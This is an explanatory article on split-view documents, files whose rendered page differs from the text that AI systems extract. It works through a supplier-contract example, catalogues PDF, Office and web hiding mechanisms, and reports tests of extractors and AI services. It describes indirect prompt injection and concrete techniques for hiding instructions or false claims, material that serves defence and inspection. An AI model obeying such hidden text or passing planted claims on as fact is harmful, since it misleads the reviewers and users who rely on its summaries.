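# Why human review of visible document content misses hidden content that AI systems read

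## How can one file show a person one text and give software another?

A document file such as a PDF contains instructions for drawing pages and usually also text that other programs can search, copy or read aloud. The drawn page and the stored text need not match. A person sees the *rendered view*, which is the page as a viewer program draws it. An AI system that summarises the document or answers questions about it often works from the *extracted text*, which separate software recovers from the same file. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, call a PDF whose rendered view and extracted text differ in meaning a split-view PDF. Other formats can have the same fault, and *split-view document* is the term for any such file.

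Many safeguards depend on a person. In *human-in-the-loop review*, someone must inspect a document before a model reads it, or approve the model's output before it takes effect. If the person and the model receive different texts, even an attentive reviewer can approve something that the displayed page does not support.

### A supplier contract on its way to approval

Suppose a manufacturer receives a 60-page contract from a supplier as a PDF. The clause displayed on page 41 renews the contract for three years unless the buyer gives notice 180 days before it ends. A purchasing officer looks through the pages, uploads the file to an AI tool and asks for a summary of the renewal terms, costs and risks. A manager reads the summary and approves the contract. This is an ordinary use of AI. *Invisible Ink* (Wermelinger, 2025), a talk for the PDF Association, lists "contract analysis for risks and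 missing terms" among current AI workflows, and *PDF support*, Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude models, gives extracting key information from legal documents as a sample use.

Between the upload and the summary, the file passes through a chain of programs. A parser opens it and extracts the text. Converters may reformat that text, and optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers text from an image of a page, may fill gaps. Routing rules determine which programs handle which files. Together, these programs and rules form the *ingestion stack*, whose output varies with the service and the type of file. According to OpenAI's *File inputs*, OpenAI's developer service sends a model with vision capabilities both the extracted text and an image of each page of a PDF, but only the text of a Word document. Anthropic's developer service also pairs each PDF page's image with its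 text. In the Claude app, the treatment of a PDF depends on its length. According to Anthropic's *Upload files to Claude*, Claude analyses text and visual elements in PDFs of up to 100 pages, but only text in PDFs of 101 to 1,000 pages. The 60-page contract would therefore reach Claude as text and images, but if 50 pages of annexes were added, Claude would receive only the text.

Tools built for large collections of files add two more steps. When a user adds a file to the store behind Microsoft's file search tool, the tool automatically parses the file, splits it into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and saves the result. When someone asks a question, the tool finds the passages that match best and gives them to the model. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. According to OpenAI's documentation, its own file search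 defaults to passages of 800 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), with neighbouring passages overlapping by 400 tokens, and gives the model at most 20 passages. Anthropic estimates that a PDF page typically contains 1,500 to 3,000 tokens of text, which would put the contract at 90,000 to 180,000 tokens. Twenty passages hold at most 16,000 tokens, so the model would write its summary from less than a fifth of the contract.

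Converting a PDF to plain text can also remove the evidence that a sentence was hidden. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark for detecting hidden instructions, that the conversion can discard the words' coordinates, their fonts and the settings that control whether a PDF viewer displays them. Without those details, nothing in the text distinguishes a hidden sentence from a visible one.

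The purchasing officer normally looks at the displayed page before the upload, and the manager looks at the finished summary. The software extracts the text between these two steps, and Liu and Ming observe that users do not ordinarily see it alongside the document. Pipelines are built on the assumption that the extracted text means the same as the page. If the extracted text of page 41 contains a different renewal clause, the manager reads a summary that is faithful to that text but not to the contract the officer saw.

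### Why PDF keeps drawing and text apart

Adobe developed PDF in the 1990s so that a document would look the same on every computer. Allison (2022), in *Brief Overview of the Portable Document Format (PDF)*, traces the format back to PostScript, a language for controlling laser printers. Printing a page requires the shapes and their positions but not the letters they represent, so a PDF can look the same on every computer without recording those letters.

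Allison, who works at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, demonstrates this with a one-page file containing the words "Hello World!". To draw the H, the file selects a font and then gives the character code for an exclamation mark, 33. The viewer draws an H because the font assigns that shape to the code. Software that extracts the text looks up the code in a separate table, named ToUnicode, which maps 33 to 72, the standard number for H. Liu and Ming stress that the font and the table are wholly independent. The table can assign any string of text to a code, whatever shape the font draws for it, and ISO 32000, the international standard for PDF, does not require the two to agree.

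The table lets people search documents whose fonts use unusual internal codes, and it lets screen readers read them aloud to blind users. Allison describes a 2002 conference paper that is a split-view document by accident, because this information is missing. The paper is legible on screen, but a reader who copies the heading "Introduction" and pastes it elsewhere gets nonsense, and a widely used extraction tool also produces nonsense from the rest of the page. An OCR program, which works from the image, produces usable text with a few errors.

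Scanners create a second kind of invisible text. Many of them photograph a paper page, run OCR on the image, and lay the recovered words over it in a mode that viewers do not display, so that users can select and copy the text. Accessibility features add more, including descriptions of pictures and replacement wording for parts of a page. Text can also disappear by mistake. Allison's list of common causes includes text outside the page, text in the same colour as the background, and text underneath an image. Wermelinger calls invisible content in PDFs "omnipresent". A reviewer who found invisible text in the supplier's contract would therefore learn very little, since a legitimate scan of a signed contract contains an invisible copy of nearly every word.

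Software can extract text in the wrong order even when every word is visible. A PDF places each run of text at a position on the page, but the file may store those runs in any order. Extraction software has to work out the reading order, usually by sorting the runs by location. When it gets the order wrong on a page with columns, it separates words that belong together. In the contract's price schedule, that could put the fee for one service beside the name of another.

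Programs also guess differently in unclear cases. If the ToUnicode table is missing, an extractor may use the font's names for its shapes or, failing that, the raw codes. If two buyers uploaded the same contract to two AI services, the two models could receive different text. Liu and Ming call a reproducible discrepancy of this kind an *extraction gap*, and they confirmed 25.

They do not regard the separation of drawing from text as a flaw in PDF, because the format is older than language models and its designers could hardly have guaranteed that the text given to a model would match the page. That seems right. The weak point came later, when people building systems that feed documents to models assumed that the extracted text could stand in for the page.

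### Hidden instructions and hidden false facts

Much of the security research on this problem concerns commands. Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for an attack in which someone steers a model through material it processes, without ever typing into the chat window. They demonstrated it on their own test applications and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) centres its definition on authority: instructions in outside content gain influence over a system although their source has no legitimate authority to direct it. The purchasing officer is entitled to tell the buyer's AI tool what to do, but the supplier is not. If the supplier used a sentence in the contract to tell the tool to leave out the renewal terms, the supplier would be trying to operate the buyer's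 software.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains that the attack is possible because many applications combine their developer's instructions and other people's data in one block of ordinary language, with no reliable way to keep the two separate. Retrieval increases the risk. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) notes that models often treat retrieved passages as trustworthy because they arrive through the system's own channel. A filter that checks only the user's question misses those passages, and one planted document can affect everyone whose question retrieves it. Once the contract is in a shared archive, a hidden command in it could influence answers to colleagues who have never opened the file.

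A supplier could also change the facts the tool reads without tampering with its instructions. Suppose the text extracted from page 41 includes a clause under which the contract ends unless both parties renew it in writing. The clause contains no command and looks like an ordinary contract term, so a tool working correctly would report that there is no automatic renewal.

Wermelinger draws the same contrast for job applications. He calls a blunt hidden order to recommend one candidate "simple to detect" and says extra years of experience or grander job titles are harder to catch. Liu and Ming focused their experiments on false claims and substituted answers. They treated whether a model would obey a hidden command as a separate question about the model's robustness.

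Training a model to ignore instructions found in documents offers no protection against a false renewal clause, because the user asked the model to report the clause's terms. Under the definitions above, a planted fact that contains no instruction is not indirect prompt injection, although both can be hidden in the same way.

### Soundness and completeness

Liu and Ming offer a test that works for planted facts, missing clauses and scrambled tables alike. Call the document D. V(D) is the set of claims that a person can see in it, and X(D) is the set of claims in the text that software extracts from it. (In their own notation X also carries a label for the extractor, since different programs can produce different sets.) The extracted text should then meet two conditions:

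- *Soundness*: X(D) contains no material claim that is absent from V(D) or contradicts it.
- *Completeness*: X(D) leaves out nothing in V(D) whose absence would change the outcome of the task.

The supplier contract could pass or fail in several ways.

| Rendered view | Extracted text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of insurance | The supplier carries full liability insurance | Soundness fails, because of an added claim |
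| Leaving early costs 40% of the remaining fees | The clause is missing | Completeness fails |
| The contract renews unless the buyer gives 180 days' notice | The contract ends unless both parties renew it in writing | Both fail: a false claim has replaced a true one |
| A scanned page | An accurate invisible copy of the words | Both hold |
| A page number in the footer | The same number in the middle of a sentence | Both hold, unless the number changes the meaning |

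The test is whether the text a person sees and the text software extracts have the same meaning, not whether all the text is visible. A scanned page with an invisible text layer therefore passes if the layer matches the print. A price schedule fails if the extracted text puts fees beside the wrong services, even if the software didn't add or lose any words.

Liu and Ming call a claim material if its presence, absence or contradiction changes the facts expected in a summary or the correct answer to a question. They could apply that rule because they had written the test documents and labelled the right answers in advance. They also inspected each document in ten PDF programs to make sure that the planted claim appeared on none of the displayed pages. A company with a real contract has no labelled answers, and what counts as material depends on what people ask. The 40% exit fee matters to a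 question about the cost of leaving but not to one about delivery dates. A check at upload therefore cannot safely dismiss a discrepancy as trivial, because nobody knows yet what people will ask.

Liu and Ming apply the same two conditions to the model's answer, which also depends on the user's request. Hidden commands fit more naturally here. An order to leave out the renewal terms fits poorly in X(D) because it is not a claim about the contract, but a summary that obeys the order lacks a material claim and fails completeness. An answer can also fail completeness without an attacker, if the renewal clause is not among the twenty passages that retrieval selects.

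### White text for search engines and PDF Mirage

People exploited this gap long before language models existed. To rank higher in search results, website owners filled their pages with white keywords on a white background, which search engines would count but visitors would not notice. Search engines came to treat the practice as deception and could remove the offending pages from their listings. Some job applicants used the same technique in résumés that employers screen with software.

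White text adds words to a page. Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017), in *PDF Mirage*, showed that a PDF could replace them. They used fonts that draw the shape of one letter for the code of another, so that the page looked normal while the stored text was something else. They tried this against three kinds of online service:

- **Assignment of reviewers to papers.** They reproduced the automatic system of INFOCOM, an academic conference, using 114 committee members from a security conference and 2,094 of those members' papers. With 100 further papers, they showed that an author could steer a submission towards a chosen reviewer by masking enough of its key words.
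- **Plagiarism detection.** They masked ten published papers and aimed for a similarity score of 5 to 15% on Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker. A score of zero would have looked unnatural, since any two texts share common phrases.
- **Search engines.** They masked five well-known papers as gibberish and submitted them for indexing. The attack worked on Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo and failed on Google.

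Markwood and colleagues explained that the services all copied the stored text out of the file and ignored the font, because running OCR on every page would have taken too much computing time. Nine years later, Luo, Zhang and Zhong (2026) used the same idea against six AI platforms that accept PDFs. Most of the platforms that relied on text extraction took in the wrong text, while those that used OCR did not.

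The manager who approves the supplier contract is less likely to notice that something is wrong than someone who clicked on a masked search result. The searcher landed on the displayed page and could see at once that it had nothing to do with the search. The manager receives a summary instead of the page and may never open page 41.

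## Which parts of a document can hold text that a reader does not see?

If the manager had opened page 41, they would have seen the correct renewal clause. The wrong version is either in a part of the file that the viewer does not display, or in a part that the viewer and the extraction software read differently.

Liu and Ming searched the PDF format for places that can hold text a reader does not see. They had a language model go through a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and propose points where programs might disagree. They then turned the proposals into 532 groups of test files. In 72 groups, different programs extracted different text from the same file. Many of these cases had a common cause, and Liu and Ming ended with 25 confirmed extraction gaps in four families. They do not claim that the list is complete.

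| Family | Gaps | What separates the two views | Needs invisible text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | A declaration gives software different text from the text on the page | No |
| Hidden semantic injection | 11 | The file contains text that the page does not visibly show | Yes |
| Reading-order split | 3 | The file stores visible words in a different order from the one a person follows | No |
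| Font-decoding split | 8 | Software has to guess the letters from incomplete font data | No |

Three of the four families, which account for 14 of the 25 gaps, do not depend on invisible text. In these cases, the reader can see every word on the rendered page, and a search for white or tiny text finds nothing.

### Declarations that replace visible text

A viewer ignores the ToUnicode table when it draws a page, so a false entry changes only the extracted text. Liu and Ming show this with a single letter. On a page headed RIDER, a common name for an addition to a contract, their example works like this:

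1. The page stores a code for each letter. The code for R is 82.
2. The viewer finds the shape for code 82 in the font and draws an R.
3. The extraction software looks up code 82 in the ToUnicode table. An accurate table gives 82, the standard number for R. The altered table gives 65, the standard number for A.
4. The software writes an A.

The altered entry applies wherever that font uses code 82, so the heading comes out as AIDEA. Anyone who read the extracted text would notice this error, but an entry can be longer than one letter, so the replacement text can be fluent.

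A PDF can also use a declaration called ActualText to specify the text that a stretch of the page represents. In Liu and Ming's example, the page shows SAFE but ActualText is set to FRAUD, so software returns FRAUD if it uses ActualText and SAFE if it ignores it. Another variant applies ActualText to single letters. Some programs support ActualText only for longer stretches, so they return a partial replacement or stray spaces.

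Like the ToUnicode table, ActualText supports searching, copying and screen readers. Liu and Ming's scanner, which looks for the structures behind their gaps, flagged this family in 0.46% of 5,000 PDFs from the web and 0.02% of 4,722 academic papers, so an inspector who finds a suspicious declaration has good reason to look further.

The easiest check is to copy a passage and compare it with the page, but the result depends on the program. Of ten programs that both display PDFs and extract their text, seven returned the false text from an altered ToUnicode table. An inspector using one of the other three would see nothing wrong. OCR is a more independent check because it reads the drawn shapes.

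### Text that the page does not visibly show

The eleven gaps in this family are what most people think of as hidden text. The text can be white on white, fully transparent, or set in a drawing mode that paints nothing. It can lie beyond the edge of the page or underneath an opaque shape. It can be too small to read, flattened to zero height, or squeezed to almost no width. PDF also has clipping areas, which limit where later drawing appears. Text can fall outside such an area, or the file can use the letters' outlines as the clipping area without painting the letters. Text can also be on a layer that is switched off.

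Most of these kinds of hidden text also have ordinary causes. *Ultraviolet*, an account of hidden PDF data by the software company OneOffTech, lists watermarks and the OCR layer on scans as ordinary uses of transparent text. It adds that programs often write out a full line of text even where a clipping area cuts part of it off. Text size has no clear cutoff between hidden and visible, because the same sentence goes from invisible to tiny to barely readable as the type grows.

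Liu and Ming's detection tool flagged invisible text in only 0.48% of the web PDFs and 0.11% of the academic papers. These rates look low, given how many office scanners add an invisible text layer. Perhaps the samples contained few scans, or the tool's rules do not flag ordinary OCR layers. Either way, the figures do not measure how common invisible text is in office archives.

An inspector can see much of this text by displaying the extracted text beside the page. The Eclectic Light Company's *Hiding text in PDFs* demonstrates this with a page from a software manual that contains three copies of one instruction to an AI. One copy is white, one is behind an image and one is in 1-point type. On the page, only the 1-point copy shows, as a faint line near the bottom corner. All three are readable in the extracted text.

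Programs that extract text from a document can miss hidden text that AI systems read. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) found that pdftotext, a widely used extraction tool, skipped text on switched-off layers and text beyond the page boundary, while ChatGPT read both. His detection tool therefore switches on every layer and enlarges the page before it looks for text. A person checking by hand can switch on layers in the viewer's layer panel, but would need a PDF editor to move the page boundary.

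### Visible words in a different order

Suppose the supplier's price schedule has three rows: installation at 4,000, support at 9,000 and training at 2,500. A person reads across each row. If the file stores the whole left column before the right one, software that follows the file's order returns "installation, support, training, 4,000, 9,000, 2,500". Every word and number is still there, but the text no longer shows that 9,000 is the price of support. Liu and Ming's two-column test does the same with letters, so the page shows ABCDEF but the extracted text is ACEBDF. Of their other two tests, one uses three columns and the other uses a short run of words on one line.

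The same storage order would be correct for a newspaper page, where people read down the left column first. An inspector therefore cannot judge the order without looking at the page. Liu and Ming's scanner flagged possible ordering problems in 1.53% of the web PDFs and 3.08% of the academic papers. It rated none of them as strong evidence, because columns and tables are common.

Some PDFs have tags that mark headings, paragraphs and tables for accessibility software and record the intended reading order. An inspector can compare that order with the order of the extracted text. If a PDF has no tags, the practical check is to read each extracted table and see whether the figures are still in the right rows.

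### Fonts that leave software guessing

A false ToUnicode entry maps a character code to a specific wrong character. In a font-decoding split, some of the information software needs is missing, and different programs handle its absence differently.

Two of the eight gaps use Type 3 fonts, which contain a small drawing program for each character and give each drawing a name. In Liu and Ming's example, which has no ToUnicode table, the page shows ABC, but extractors that rely on these names return CAB. A check that only counted characters would pass the file because both versions contain the same three letters.

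The other six gaps involve composite fonts, which can hold very large character sets. Each test file lacks one descriptive field, but viewers display the text as before. When one of these fields is missing, some extractors read the codes in pairs and return Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters instead of the English text on the page. An attacker has less control over the result than with a false declaration, because the output depends on how the extractor handles the missing field. A wrong character in an account number or a price could still change an answer.

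The scanner flagged incomplete font data in 6.81% of the academic papers but only 0.24% of the web PDFs. Many papers are produced with LaTeX, a typesetting system whose tools often embed Type 3 fonts without a ToUnicode table. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the flagged papers by hand and found them all harmless. An inspector who finds such a font should compare the extracted text with OCR of the page before suspecting anyone of tampering.

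### PDF data outside the page

A PDF can also contain data that isn't part of any page. *Hidden Data and Metadata in Adobe PDF Files* (2008), a US National Security Agency guide for people who publish documents, sorts hidden PDF data into eleven kinds. Besides layers and obscured text, they include attached files, scripts, stored form entries, reviewers' comments, search indexes and leftover data that the document no longer uses.

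A file can also keep earlier versions of its text. A program may save an edited PDF by adding the changes to the end of the file, where they override the old content without erasing it. Adobe Acrobat's Examine Document command searches a file for this kind of hidden material.

Attachments need particular care because some businesses rely on them. An electronic invoice may be a PDF with an attached data file from which an accounting system reads the amounts. If a clerk approves the displayed invoice and a program pays the amount in the attached file, the clerk and the program have used two records. Europass, the European CV service, attaches a structured copy of the CV for its online editor to reload. OneOffTech notes that extraction software does not open attachments unless a developer tells it to, so an inspector needs to know what the workflow reads and then open the attached file.

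Developers have reasons to use material that the page does not show. In one OneOffTech project on very long documents, software used the bookmarks and tags to find the relevant sections, which made the work about 50% faster and used roughly 70% fewer tokens. But someone has to write the bookmarks, and they can stop matching the headings on the pages.

### Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

A modern Office file is a ZIP archive of XML files. In a Word document, the main text, footnotes, comments and styles can each have their own file. Developers of extraction software have to choose which of these files it reads.

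Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, placed a unique marker in each location that can hold text and searched for the markers in the output of ten popular extractors. At 31 locations, the output of at least one extractor differed from the displayed document. Of these, 19 held text that a reader would not see but an extractor returned, and 12 held visible text that an extractor dropped.

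**Word.** Eight of the 12 locations with dropped text are in Word documents. Extractors left out text in headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and other places. In Li's example, the footer of a pump manual gives the maximum safe pressure as 80 psi, and a summary made from the body text alone omits the limit. Some extractors also drop tracked insertions. If the buyer's lawyer had added a shorter notice period to a Word draft of the supplier contract with change tracking on, such an extractor would have left it out. Wording deleted with tracking on stays in the file until someone accepts the deletion, even if the reader has set Word to hide the markup.

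Word can also hide selected text completely, and a few hidden letters can reverse a finding. In one of Li's test files, the page shows "authorized", but a hidden "un" in front of it makes the extracted word "unauthorized". Pictures and tables can carry *alternative text*, a description for people who cannot see them. A sighted reviewer normally doesn't see this text, though a blind colleague using a screen reader would hear it. Li used a picture's alternative text to hide a false claim that a vendor had approval.

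Excel users can hide rows, columns and whole sheets, and they do so for good reasons, such as keeping a lookup table out of the way. Excel also has a "very hidden" setting, which leaves a sheet out of the program's list of sheets to unhide.

Excel can also display a different value from the one it stores. A cell that stores 1,000,000 shows $1,000 if its format displays figures in thousands. A cell with a formula also stores the last calculated result. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example in which Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file and shows 57,299, but an extractor that cannot calculate reads the stored result, which an attacker has set to 92,874. An inspector who selects the cell sees the unformatted number or the formula, but must compare the sheet with the extracted text to find the stored result.

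In PowerPoint, speaker notes, hidden slides and objects beyond the edge of a slide can hold text that an audience does not see. Extracted text can also be in a different order from what the audience reads, because the Office file format does not define a reading order for the text boxes on a slide. Li made a slide with three boxes that read "Contractor indemnifies Client" from left to right. Extractors that followed the order in the file, or sorted the boxes strictly by exact vertical position, returned "Client indemnifies Contractor", which shifts the duty to pay to the other party.

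Whether speaker notes count as hidden depends on which view the reviewer uses. Li compares extracted text with the slide show and so treats notes as invisible. Liu and colleagues use the normal editing window, where PowerPoint displays notes in a separate pane, and leave notes out of their list of 21 Office mechanisms. Both choices are valid, but an organisation that says "we reviewed the presentation" would need to specify which view it means.

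The two studies also found different rates of hidden content in ordinary files. Li found hidden sheets in 6% of 917 spreadsheets from a collection of government documents and from national open-data websites. Liu and colleagues found them in under 2% of 2,000 spreadsheets from a research collection. Hidden text appeared in 7% of Li's Word documents and in under 2% of Liu and colleagues'. In Li's sample, 71% of presentations had speaker notes and 56% of Word documents had footers. Because notes and footers are so common, their presence does not indicate intent, and an inspector has to read them.

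### Web pages and invisible characters

A web page's styling rules can keep text off the screen. Murray lists several methods, including switching off an element's display, making it transparent, moving it far beyond the edge of the window and covering it with an image. Designers use the same rules for menus that open on a click and for labels meant only for screen readers. HTML comments, which developers use to leave notes for each other, never appear on the displayed page. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite research in which such comments remained in the raw text supplied to a model.

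*Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of 6,200 pages in the style of social media, plants text in five places because text there commonly survives conversion into model input: hidden passages, off-screen text, alternative text, accessibility labels and zero-width characters. A browser's page-source view shows HTML comments and the text in the original page. Its developer tools also show text that scripts have added since the page loaded.

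Unlike everything above, zero-width characters need no formatting to stay invisible. They are part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. Some control how letters join in scripts such as Persian, and others help to build emoji. Pasting text into a plain text editor reveals white text but usually not zero-width characters. An inspector who reads the extracted text can therefore miss them unless the editor displays character codes.

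Unicode also contains lookalikes, such as a Cyrillic letter with the same shape as a Latin A. The reader sees a normal word, but a language model receives a different sequence of characters. OCR will probably transcribe the lookalike as the Latin letter, which can mislead an inspector.

### What counts as metadata

People often call all of this "metadata". *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (2021) quotes an older NSA text that uses the heading "Meta-data and Document Properties" for "substantial hidden information about the document". Strictly, metadata is data about a document or one of its parts. It includes the title, author and creation date, the tags that mark a heading, and the alternative text that describes a picture. The text of a comment is content, although its author's name and date are metadata.

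By the same test, these are not metadata:

- white, transparent or off-page text
- attachments and earlier versions of a page
- the wording of comments and tracked changes
- speaker notes, hidden slides, and hidden rows or sheets
- HTML comments and text that styling hides
- invisible Unicode characters

ActualText is a borderline case. The file stores it as metadata attached to a passage, but some extractors output it in place of the passage.

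The NSA's 2008 guide lists metadata as one of eleven kinds of hidden data. A PDF can store metadata in an older record called the document information dictionary, a newer one in a format called XMP, or both, so deleting the author's name from one record can leave it in the other.

Removing a file's metadata may not make it safe for an AI system to read. OneOffTech tried ten extraction tools, some in several configurations. Most ignored the document's properties, while most of the open-source ones returned its invisible text. Cleaning the properties protects the author's privacy, but with those tools it would have removed the data least likely to reach the model.

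### Hiding places and how to inspect them

| Hiding place | Honest use | Visible on the page? | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToUnicode table | Search, copying, screen readers | The drawn letters are; the declared letters are not | Compare copied text with OCR of the page |
| ActualText | Accessibility and copying | The drawn text is; the replacement is not | List the declarations in the file and compare them with the page |
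| White, transparent, unpainted, tiny or covered text | OCR layers on scans, watermarks | No, or only as a speck | Display the extracted text beside the page |
| Text off the page or on a switched-off layer | Cropped material, optional detail in drawings | No | Switch on all layers and enlarge the page boundary |
| Stored reading order | Columns and tables | The words are; their stored order is not | Read the extracted tables row by row |
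| Incomplete font data | Papers made with LaTeX | The letters are | Compare extracted text with OCR |
| Document properties | Cataloguing and searching | No | Open the properties window; check both records in a PDF |
| PDF attachments | Electronic invoices, reusable CV data | No | Open the attachments panel and read the files |
| Alternative text | Descriptions for blind readers | No | Open the description of each picture and table |
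| Comments and tracked changes | Review and negotiation | Depends on the view | Display all comments and changes |
| Word headers, footers and footnotes | Limits, references, page numbers | Yes, but extractors may drop them | Check that they appear in the extracted text |
| Speaker notes, hidden slides, off-slide text | Presenting, spare material | Not in the slide show | Use the notes view and list every object on each slide |
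| Hidden rows, columns and sheets | Lookup tables, working data | No | Unhide them; use a file inspector for "very hidden" sheets |
| Number formats and stored formula results | Readable figures, faster opening | The displayed value is; the stored value may not be | Compare the displayed and extracted values |
| HTML comments and hidden elements | Developers' notes, menus, screen-reader labels | No | Read the page source and use the developer tools |
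| Zero-width characters | Joining letters, building emoji | No | Use an editor that shows character codes |
| Lookalike characters | Writing in other alphabets | Yes, as a familiar letter | Use an editor that shows character codes |

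## How much of the hidden content reaches the AI model?

Hidden text can change an AI tool's answer only if the extraction software returns it, the service passes it to the model and the model uses it. Researchers measure how often this happens by planting known text in test files, then looking for it in the extracted text or the model's answer. The results vary widely between products, and sometimes between two ways of accessing the same model.

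Planted text that appears in an answer must have reached the model. When the text is missing from the answer, the software may have dropped it before it reached the model, or the model may have received it and left it out. Counts based on answers therefore give only a minimum for how much planted text the models received.

### What extraction software returns

*The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, July 2025) tested five data loaders, the components that open files for a retrieval system. It used 19 techniques for hiding or altering text in Word, HTML and PDF files, and the attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. It also reported high success rates against six complete retrieval systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. The 74.4% figure combines results across formats and techniques, and it describes the loaders of mid-2025.

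In 2026, Liu and Ming tested their 25 PDF extraction gaps one at a time. For each gap, they made a one-page file containing a unique marker and ran it through 16 PDF processing stacks. Ten of the stacks both display PDFs and extract their text, so Liu and Ming could compare each stack's extracted text with its own image of the page, first using OCR and then by inspecting every image themselves. The other six only extract or convert text for other software.

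| Kind of program | Gaps exposed, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Displays PDFs and extracts text | PDFium 22, MuPDF 19, PDF Expert 19, PDFBox 18, Poppler 17, Foxit 16, PDF.js 15, Xpdf 12, Ghostscript 11, Adobe Acrobat 9 |
| Extracts text for other software | PyPDF 20, Docling 18, PDFMiner 17, Unstructured 17, OpenDataLoader 11, LlamaParse 10 |

Each gap worked on at least one program. All the programs had gaps, with the most in PDFium, which displays PDFs in Google's Chrome browser, and the fewest in Adobe Acrobat. Acrobat's score looks slightly better than it should because the program failed to export any text on several of the font tests, and Liu and Ming recorded those failures separately from exposed gaps. A missing passage is less dangerous than a false one, but a model still cannot report the renewal clause if it never receives it.

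Some hiding methods worked almost everywhere. All ten display programs returned text that was fully transparent, too small to read or squeezed to almost no width, but only three returned text beyond the edge of the page. ActualText, the declaration that can replace a visible passage, produced the false wording in five of the ten display programs and in none of the six text pipelines.

### What seven AI services repeated in March 2026

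Liu and Ming then looked for the false text in the answers of seven commercial AI services. They sent files through each service's application programming interface (API), which developers use to build a model into their own software. They chose the most capable PDF-reading model that each vendor offered through its API in March 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4.2, and three Chinese models, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1.

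Liu and Ming used one-page documents and two tasks. In the first task, the page shows a short news story, such as a public library reopening after repairs, while the extracted text contains a false claim. They asked for a summary of two or three sentences and counted a success if the summary presented the claim as part of the story. A summary that only warned about hidden text did not count.

In the second task, the model had to answer a question using only the document. The page showed a short answer, such as the review code LARK-27, but the extracted text contained a different one, such as LARK-27XQ9. Eleven gaps suited both tasks, bringing the total to 36 combinations of gap and task. Neither prompt mentioned hidden text, and the planted passages contained no commands.

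To rule out the possibility that a model produced a false claim by chance, Liu and Ming removed the gap from all 36 documents and left the visible page and the prompt unchanged. They ran each control document five times on each of the seven services. None of the 1,260 runs produced the false claim or answer.

False text reached the answers of every service when the gaps were in place. Of the 25 gaps, the number that worked ranged from 12 on Gemini 3 to 21 on GPT-5.4, with an average of about 16.

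Liu and Ming made ten separate calls for each test and counted a gap as exposed if any call succeeded, so a gap that worked on only 10% of calls would have a 65% chance of being counted. If most gaps had worked only once or twice, the totals would exaggerate the problem.

Most gaps that worked at all worked nearly every time. In the summary task, 69 pairs of gap and service had at least one success, and 65 of them succeeded in eight or more of the ten calls. In the question task, 96 out of 100 did. Ten calls are too few to give a precise rate. Liu and Ming calculate that a gap that succeeded in all ten could have a true success rate as low as 72%.

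The services also differed in what they let through. All eleven hidden-text gaps and all three false declarations worked on GPT-5.4. Liu and Ming report success with all three reading-order gaps only on Qwen-Long. Kimi K2.6 usually kept out whole hidden paragraphs, so its summaries were mostly clean. But it often let through a few hidden characters attached to a visible line, and then gave the wrong review code.

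The scores are more useful for comparing services and routes, which all received the same files, than for estimating how much hidden text in ordinary files reaches a model. GPT-5.4's score of 21 out of 25, for example, does not mean that 84% of such text reaches it. Liu and Ming kept a gap in their catalogue only if they had already seen it work on some program, and the score counts rare and common constructions equally. Their test pages also contained little other text, whereas a short summary of a 60-page contract might leave out a false passage because there is so much else to cover.

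### The same model through different routes

A company can often use the same model through the vendor's API, the vendor's chat website or a cloud provider that hosts the model. Each route can have its own software for processing files before they reach the model. Liu and Ming tried several routes with their one-page files.

| Model | Vendor's API | Web chat | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
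| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | Not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17 | 14 | Not tested |
| Qwen | 17 (Qwen-Long) | 13 (Qwen 3.5) | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | Not tested |

Web chat was safer than the API for some models and less safe for others. The Qwen row compares two different models, so it is weaker evidence of how web chat and the API differ. Liu and Ming tested the chat websites by hand, so a difference of one or two gaps may mean little. The larger differences, especially Gemini's, are more likely to be real.

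Results can also depend on the cloud provider. Four gaps that worked on GPT-5.4 through OpenAI's own API did not work through Azure: text off the page, tiny text, text flattened to zero height and one reading-order gap. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same number of gaps worked through Amazon as through Anthropic.

The APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic supply the extracted text alongside a picture of each page, so the model still receives hidden text and has to notice any conflict with the picture itself. GPT-5.4, which had both, got the highest score of the seven.

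Anthropic's larger, more capable models were no safer than its small one. Liu and Ming ran the files on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the same 15 gaps let hidden content reach all three. The simplest explanation is that the models share one ingestion stack.

Processing the document on one's own computer did not keep false text out of the model's input either. Ollama and LM Studio are desktop applications that run models locally and extract the text of a PDF themselves. Liu and Ming could read the extracted text in the model's input directly instead of inferring it from an answer. They found false text for 16 gaps in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Two gaps failed in both applications because neither reads ActualText. LM Studio timed out in three of the font tests.

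Developers who build their own tools face the same variation inside one framework. LangChain, a widely used toolkit for AI applications, lets a developer choose among several PDF loaders. Liu and Ming gave seven of them a file that showed LARK-27 and had the hidden suffix XQ9:

- Four loaders returned LARK-27XQ9.
- Docling returned XQ9LARK-27.
- Unstructured returned LARK-27X.
- OpenDataLoader returned LARK-27, which matches the page.

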